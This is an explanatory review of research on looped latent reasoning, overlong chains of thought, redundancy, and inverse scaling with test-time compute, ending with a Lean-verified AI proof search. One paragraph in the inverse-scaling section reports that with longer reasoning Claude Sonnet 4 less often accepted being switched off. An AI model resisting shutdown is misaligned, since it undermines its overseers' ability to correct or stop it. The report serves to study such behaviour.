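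According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, the number of loops a problem requires depends on its depth, while the number of written steps depends on its total size. For 1,024 swaps, that means about ten loops or about a thousand written steps. These counts make loops look somewhat more efficient than they are, because each loop recomputes every position and each written step computes only one. Loops also save no memory in Zhou and Lu's construction. A chain of thought can also use randomness to estimate the number of solutions to some problems where counting them exactly is infeasible. *A Formal Comparison* proves that, under standard assumptions, loops without randomness cannot match this in general.

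### How many loops help in practice

In trained models, the benefit of looping usually runs out after a few passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which were trained with four loops and also write a chain of thought. The researchers then ran them with one to eight loops per token. These are their scores on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems:

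| Loops | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 69.0% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain came by the third loop, and the larger model's accuracy fell by almost half between four loops and eight. Many questions did not need four loops. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, a learned stopping rule gave 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% for four loops on every question.

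Looping helped the models use what they had stored, but it did not help them store more facts. In a test with invented biographies, small models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. On nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer block run four times was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn three-hop questions. This fits Zhang, Wang and colleagues' account of why models fail two-hop questions, because a second pass lets the lower layers look up a fact about an entity that the first pass found.

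The decline beyond four loops may occur because the final layers were trained on hidden states from a certain number of passes, so additional passes give them unfamiliar input. *dLoop* (2026) suggests this explanation for a model that fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The model's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.2% with two extra loops and fell to 78.2% with three, although training had covered both. Accuracy stayed at about 78% with four and five extra loops, which training had not covered.

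Results vary widely among other models. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), a model answered 198 graduate-level science questions with various fixed numbers of hidden iterations and was most accurate with a single iteration. The small models in Chen's *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) needed a minimum number of loops that rose with the complexity of the task. On a network task, they also handled harder problems than those in training.

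*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that five models trained identically except for their random starting point responded differently to extra loops. One performed the same, one improved steadily, and three improved at first and then got worse.

Comparisons between looped and ordinary models can also mislead when the models run at different multiples of their training depth. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compares three models trained to apply 24 layers to each token: six layers four times, twelve layers twice, or 24 layers once. At eight times the training depth, they scored 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828 on one task, and the differences were within the variation between training runs. Running each model's block 32 times appears to favour looping, with scores of 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490, but that is eight times the training depth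 for the first model and 32 times for the last.

Better designs can raise the limit on useful loops. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks. Earlier looped versions usually stopped at two loops. They found that with more loops, the hidden states grew unstable and each loop tended to reuse the same subnetworks. They scaled down each layer's changes, added the original input back in at every loop, and selected subnetworks separately for each loop. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then improved up to nine loops, and its average score across a set of tests rose from 42.4% to 47.7%.

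That comparison gave the looped model far more computation. When computation was nearly equal, a 700-million-parameter version did best with five loops, but its average score rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate number of loops worked best for a given amount of training computation.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a price on this. They trained models with one, two, four and eight loops and fitted their loss with a formula in which a block of $N$ parameters, used $r$ times, counts as

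$$r^{0.46} N$$

parameters. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block is as good as adding new ones, and an exponent of 0 that it is useless. With 0.46, four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 different blocks, and eight passes about 2.6. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

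## When a longer chain of thought stops helping or does harm

When people say that a model "overthinks", they may mean that the later part of its chain of thought is unnecessary because the model could already have given the same answer, that extra tokens still raise accuracy but by less and less, or that extra tokens lower accuracy.

To show that the later steps in a chain of thought are unnecessary, researchers have to cut the chain short and find that the model still answers correctly. To show that the gains from longer chains shrink, they have to measure accuracy on the same questions at several reasoning budgets. To show harm, they have to find lower accuracy at a larger budget and rule out other explanations. These claims need separate evidence because a chain can contain many useless steps that do no harm, and a model can change some correct answers to wrong ones while its overall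 accuracy rises.

### Why long answers are often wrong

Models write more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so long chains would be less accurate on average even if every extra token helped. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 attempt 150 competition problems three times each. The model was right 93% of the time when its chains were around 300 words long, but 44% of the time in the longest tenth of chains, which averaged about 4,500 words. This comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

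Comparing several answers to the same question removes that problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses 16 chains per question and subtracts each question's average before looking for correlations. *Re²* (2026) uses 128 answers per problem and finds that longer answers to the same problem tended to be less accurate. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest when an answer's length was near or slightly below the average for correct answers. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length, and it stayed low on the hardest ones.

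A long chain of thought may be a symptom of an error rather than its cause, because a model that takes a wrong turn early may write a great deal while it tries to recover. *Re²* cut chains off at various points, had the model complete them, and compared the results with fresh attempts. Accuracy fell further the longer the model had followed a wrong path, and the model rarely recovered. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to control it themselves, for instance by ending the reasoning early or by adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop.

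### The shortest sufficient prefix

Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a correct chain a model needs:

1. Software divides the chain into $N$ steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "wait" and "therefore".
2. It keeps only the first step, ends the model's thinking there, and makes the model answer.
3. It repeats this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on.
4. The smallest number of steps that produces the correct answer is $k^*$.

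The redundancy of the chain is the share of steps after that point:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

They applied this to 1,880 correct chains from four models, on 60 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500. The table gives average redundancy, with separate figures for the hardest of MATH500's five levels. The last column covers the case where GPT-4o mini, instead of the original model, read the shortened chains and answered.

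| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MATH500, hardest level | MATH500, GPT-4o mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 31.0% |

Across the eight combinations of model and test, redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct chains. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on one problem about the domain of $\log x^2$, although the first settled the answer. But it needed all 45 of its steps on a problem about converting between number bases.

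The procedure never tests an empty chain, so if a model can answer a question directly, its first step appears sufficient even though it contributed nothing. This may be common, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems without any reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) included the empty chain in tests of models that reason about images, and it was often the shortest sufficient chain. Redundancy may therefore be high partly because the questions were easy for the models.

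The last column of the table also shows that Qwen3's redundancy fell from 91% to 31% when another model had to finish the work. Qwen3 can presumably complete much of the solution in its hidden states after the interruption, so not all of the missing steps were empty repetition.

A model also cannot stop at $k^*$ in practice, because finding that point requires knowing the correct answer. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two steps in a row mentioned the same final number. It removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation.

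### Checking an answer that was already right

Zhai and colleagues count every check that confirms a correct answer as redundant. Such a check doesn't change the answer, but the value of checking can be seen only across many chains, including those in which the draft answer was wrong.

*First Try Matters* (2025) measures how much models gain by continuing to reason after their first candidate answer. In the chains it analyses, this later reasoning took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they did some of this checking where it was least useful.

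Whether checking pays depends on how good the checker is. Suppose a model proposes steps that are right with probability $\mu$. It wrongly rejects a right step with probability $e_-$, wrongly accepts a wrong one with probability $e_+$, and tries again after each rejection. For a problem with $n$ steps, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as

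$$\bar{T} = \frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

The denominator is the chance that the model accepts a proposal. The probability that an accepted step is right is therefore

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

With $\mu = 0.8$, $e_- = 0.1$ and $e_+ = 0.3$, checking raises the reliability of each step from 80% to 92%. Over ten steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from 11% to 45%, but this takes about 13 attempts instead of ten. Most checks only confirm a step that was already right. If the checker accepts wrong steps as often as right ones, reliability stays at 80% despite the extra computation.

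In practice, a rejection may also be a sign that the problem is too hard for the model and that another attempt will do no better. According to the same paper, checking then helps only if the checker rejects fewer correct steps.

### The stopping-time proof

Zhai and colleagues also explain redundancy mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer regardless of length, and according to their theorem, stopping after a finite time on average is never optimal under such a reward.

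In their model, solving a problem takes $K$ successful advances. At each step the reasoner can try to advance, which succeeds with probability $p$, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. The reward is 1 if it has made at least $K$ advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any stopping rule with a finite average length. It makes some finite number of attempts, $M$, before it stops.
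2. All $M$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^M$, which is greater than zero. The rule therefore sometimes stops without a solution.
3. Now change the rule so that, whenever it would stop with fewer than $K$ advances, it keeps trying until it has $K$. The changed rule succeeds with probability 1.
4. The changed rule earns a higher reward, so the original was not optimal.

But step 3 also supplies a counterexample. A reasoner that keeps trying to advance until it has $K$ successes is certain to succeed, and needs only $K/p$ attempts on average, or six when $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$. This rule is optimal and has a finite average length, so the theorem as stated is false.

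The mistake in step 2 is treating the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes. A reasoner that continues until it succeeds never stops with only failures.

The argument does work for a reasoner that cannot tell whether its attempts have succeeded. Wherever it stops, some risk of failure remains that another attempt would reduce. But the incentive to continue soon becomes tiny. If one success is enough and each attempt has an even chance of succeeding, ten attempts leave a risk of about 0.1%, and an eleventh lowers it only to about 0.05%. The argument also depends on progress never being lost and the context window never filling up.

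A reasoner that stops as soon as it has the solution earns the same reward as one that first adds a thousand idle steps, so this kind of training neither discourages nor requires redundant steps. Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting a small penalty $\lambda$ for each step, which would favour the shorter chain. The penalty would also lead a model to end attempts that are likely to add less than $\lambda$ to the chance of success, so too large a penalty would make it give up on hard problems.

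### Smaller gains from larger budgets

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning directly. They ended it at a fixed number of tokens and added "Wait" if the model tried to finish earlier. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, a DeepSeek-R1 model and s1, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025:

| Thinking tokens | R1 32B | s1 32B | R1's gain per extra 1,000 tokens |
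|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 6.4 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 4.4 points |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 1.9 points |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 1.8 points |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 0.5 points |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | −0.2 points |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the accuracies and differ somewhat from the marginal gains the paper reports. The gain in the range ending at 12,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the gain in the first range.

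The evidence of harm at 16,000 tokens is much weaker. R1's drop of 0.9 points is about half of one problem. With one answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy should change in steps of 1.7 points. The reported figures don't fit those steps, so their precision is doubtful. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

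The best token budget depended strongly on question difficulty. On MATH500, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest, so a single budget for all questions would be too long for some and too short for others.

The best length also varies by problem. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that grouped DeepSeek-R1's solutions to each problem by length. Accuracy was substantially lower beyond each problem's best range. In multiplication, solution length made no difference for numbers of up to six digits, because the model always succeeded, and little difference above twelve digits, because it almost always failed. For numbers in between, accuracy rose with length and then fell.

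In those experiments the model chose how long to reason, so the best range describes how long successful solutions tend to be. Stopping a struggling model at that length would not necessarily produce a correct answer.

### Correct answers that models abandon

A model may reach the right answer and then reject it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, R1 correctly answered 220 to a counting problem. By 8,000 tokens it had begun to raise the possibility of double counting, and it changed the answer to 198. The researchers examined 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer.

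They also report that such losses outnumber corrections from about 7,000 tokens onwards, but their counts are inconsistent. They list 31 lost answers from 1,000 tokens onwards and 83 from 16,000 onwards, although the first count should include the second.

Caldarella and colleagues provide better evidence that models lose correct answers. They made models answer after every line of reasoning, and counted the chains that reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, this happened in 3.9% to 7.8% of cases, depending on the model. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures, full reasoning doubled the accuracy of the model R1-VL from 26.2% to 52.8%. But R1-VL also lost many correct answers while reasoning, and would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at the first correct one.

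The 68.5% is partly luck, because a model that often changes its answer has many chances to hit the right one. Ten independent guesses among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models lost correct answers more often on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), which guessing alone would not explain. But the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty. Common early-stopping methods shortened the chains without reducing these losses.

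The accumulated text may be part of the cause. Metel and colleagues had two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 add extra rounds of thought on five sets of questions. When the models could attend to everything they had written, accuracy peaked after two extra rounds, at 7% and 9% above normal, and then fell. In another version, the software kept only the question, the first thought and the shortest later thought. Accuracy then settled at 14% above normal for the smaller model and at least 9.5% for the larger one, even with a hundred rounds or more.

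One would expect this if old thoughts compete with useful ones for attention. But selecting short thoughts may also matter, since these are more often correct. The extra rounds stopped doing harm, but most brought no further improvement.

### Inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed tasks around particular weaknesses.

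In the distractor tasks, the prompt states, for example, that someone has an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of Python code, appear between the description of the fruits and the question.

In the false-correlation task, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours correlate with the true grades at 0.73, far more strongly than the other details do. The constraint task has 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who has which job and lives in which house.

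The researchers varied length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens, and compared average accuracy at each requested amount. In the natural version, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. These are the results of the controlled version for three of the nine models:

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
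|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with probability statements | falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | stable | no severe decline |
| Counting with Python code | falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | improves | no significant change |
| Predicting grades without examples | gets worse | little clear change | gets worse |
| Logic puzzles | improves, falls, then recovers | mostly unclear, improves on the largest | falls |

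The controlled version is the better test of whether length causes errors. It uses the same questions for each requested amount of reasoning, so the questions that confuse the model appear in every group. However, a request to think hard may also suggest to the model that a trivial question is difficult.

In the natural version, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on counting problems with five probability statements fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. All three models also did worse on the logic puzzles when they wrote more. Confusion may have caused both the length and the errors, which would explain why accuracy on the puzzles fell consistently in the natural version but showed mixed results in the controlled one. Running out of tokens doesn't explain the decline, since the models had 16,000 for reasoning and even the largest puzzles need only about 6,400.

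The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4's reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 resisted distractors better, but familiar wording misled it. One question began like the birthday paradox, a puzzle about people in a room sharing a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to apply the paradox's solution instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on such questions, probably because it no longer recognised the paradox.

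On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 without reasoning relied mostly on study hours. The longer it reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. When the prompt included examples of students with their grades, errors shrank and most models no longer got worse as they reasoned longer. The examples also supplied new information about how grades depend on study and sleep.

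Gema and colleagues also found one clear change in attitude. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Questions about being switched off have no correct answer, so this is a change in what the models express, not a loss of accuracy.

These models were from 2025, and later training may have removed some of their weaknesses. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the natural version on other tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were better on two tests and worse on two others. With misleading passages in the prompt, longer answers were worse for every model on every test. Confusion could again explain some of this, so the study is not a full retest. Its results are consistent with the unreliable benefit of larger thinking budgets on long inputs.

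### A proof on the third day of a run

Some long computations produce major results. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.

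The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes the value by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance and $d$ its degree, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most researchers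 had not expected such a speedup.

Unlike the counting questions, the task is extremely hard. But as with the product digit, no information is missing, since the truth of the conjecture follows from the axioms of mathematics.

Progress on a formal proof can also be checked. Lean, a program that verifies every step, accepted the result. R1 had only its own judgement to rely on when it doubted its correct count of 220. Human judgement about proofs can fail too. Aaronson recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted proof of the same conjecture that turned out to be wrong.

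A long search is more reliable with an exact checker. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand yields a correct proof. With a perfect checker, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding one, and the failed attempts only take time. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong proofs, the first proof it accepts is correct only about 9% of the time, so a search that stops there has usually stopped too soon, with a wrong proof.

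The checker also removes the difficulty in the stopping-time argument, because it shows when the system has succeeded. The system can keep a proved result while it explores something else, so later work need not undo earlier progress. After the first proof, PSI gave the system related problems. The system improved the result twice while working on them, and Lean accepted the final version.

Lean's verdict follows from the proof itself, so it adds only usable information, but this can greatly help a model that cannot reliably find its own mistakes. If the system consulted Lean during the run as well as at the end, each error message gave it a reason to change direction that a model rereading its own chain of thought would lack. Other long tasks, such as programming with automatic tests, offer similar feedback. Experimental results can also add facts that were not in the context window.

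A search by many instances also uses computation differently from extending a single chain. Separate attempts don't all share the same bad start, and a dead end need not stay in the context of the next attempt. This single success shows that days of computation can help, but not how quickly the benefit of further computation shrank during the run or how often comparable runs fail.
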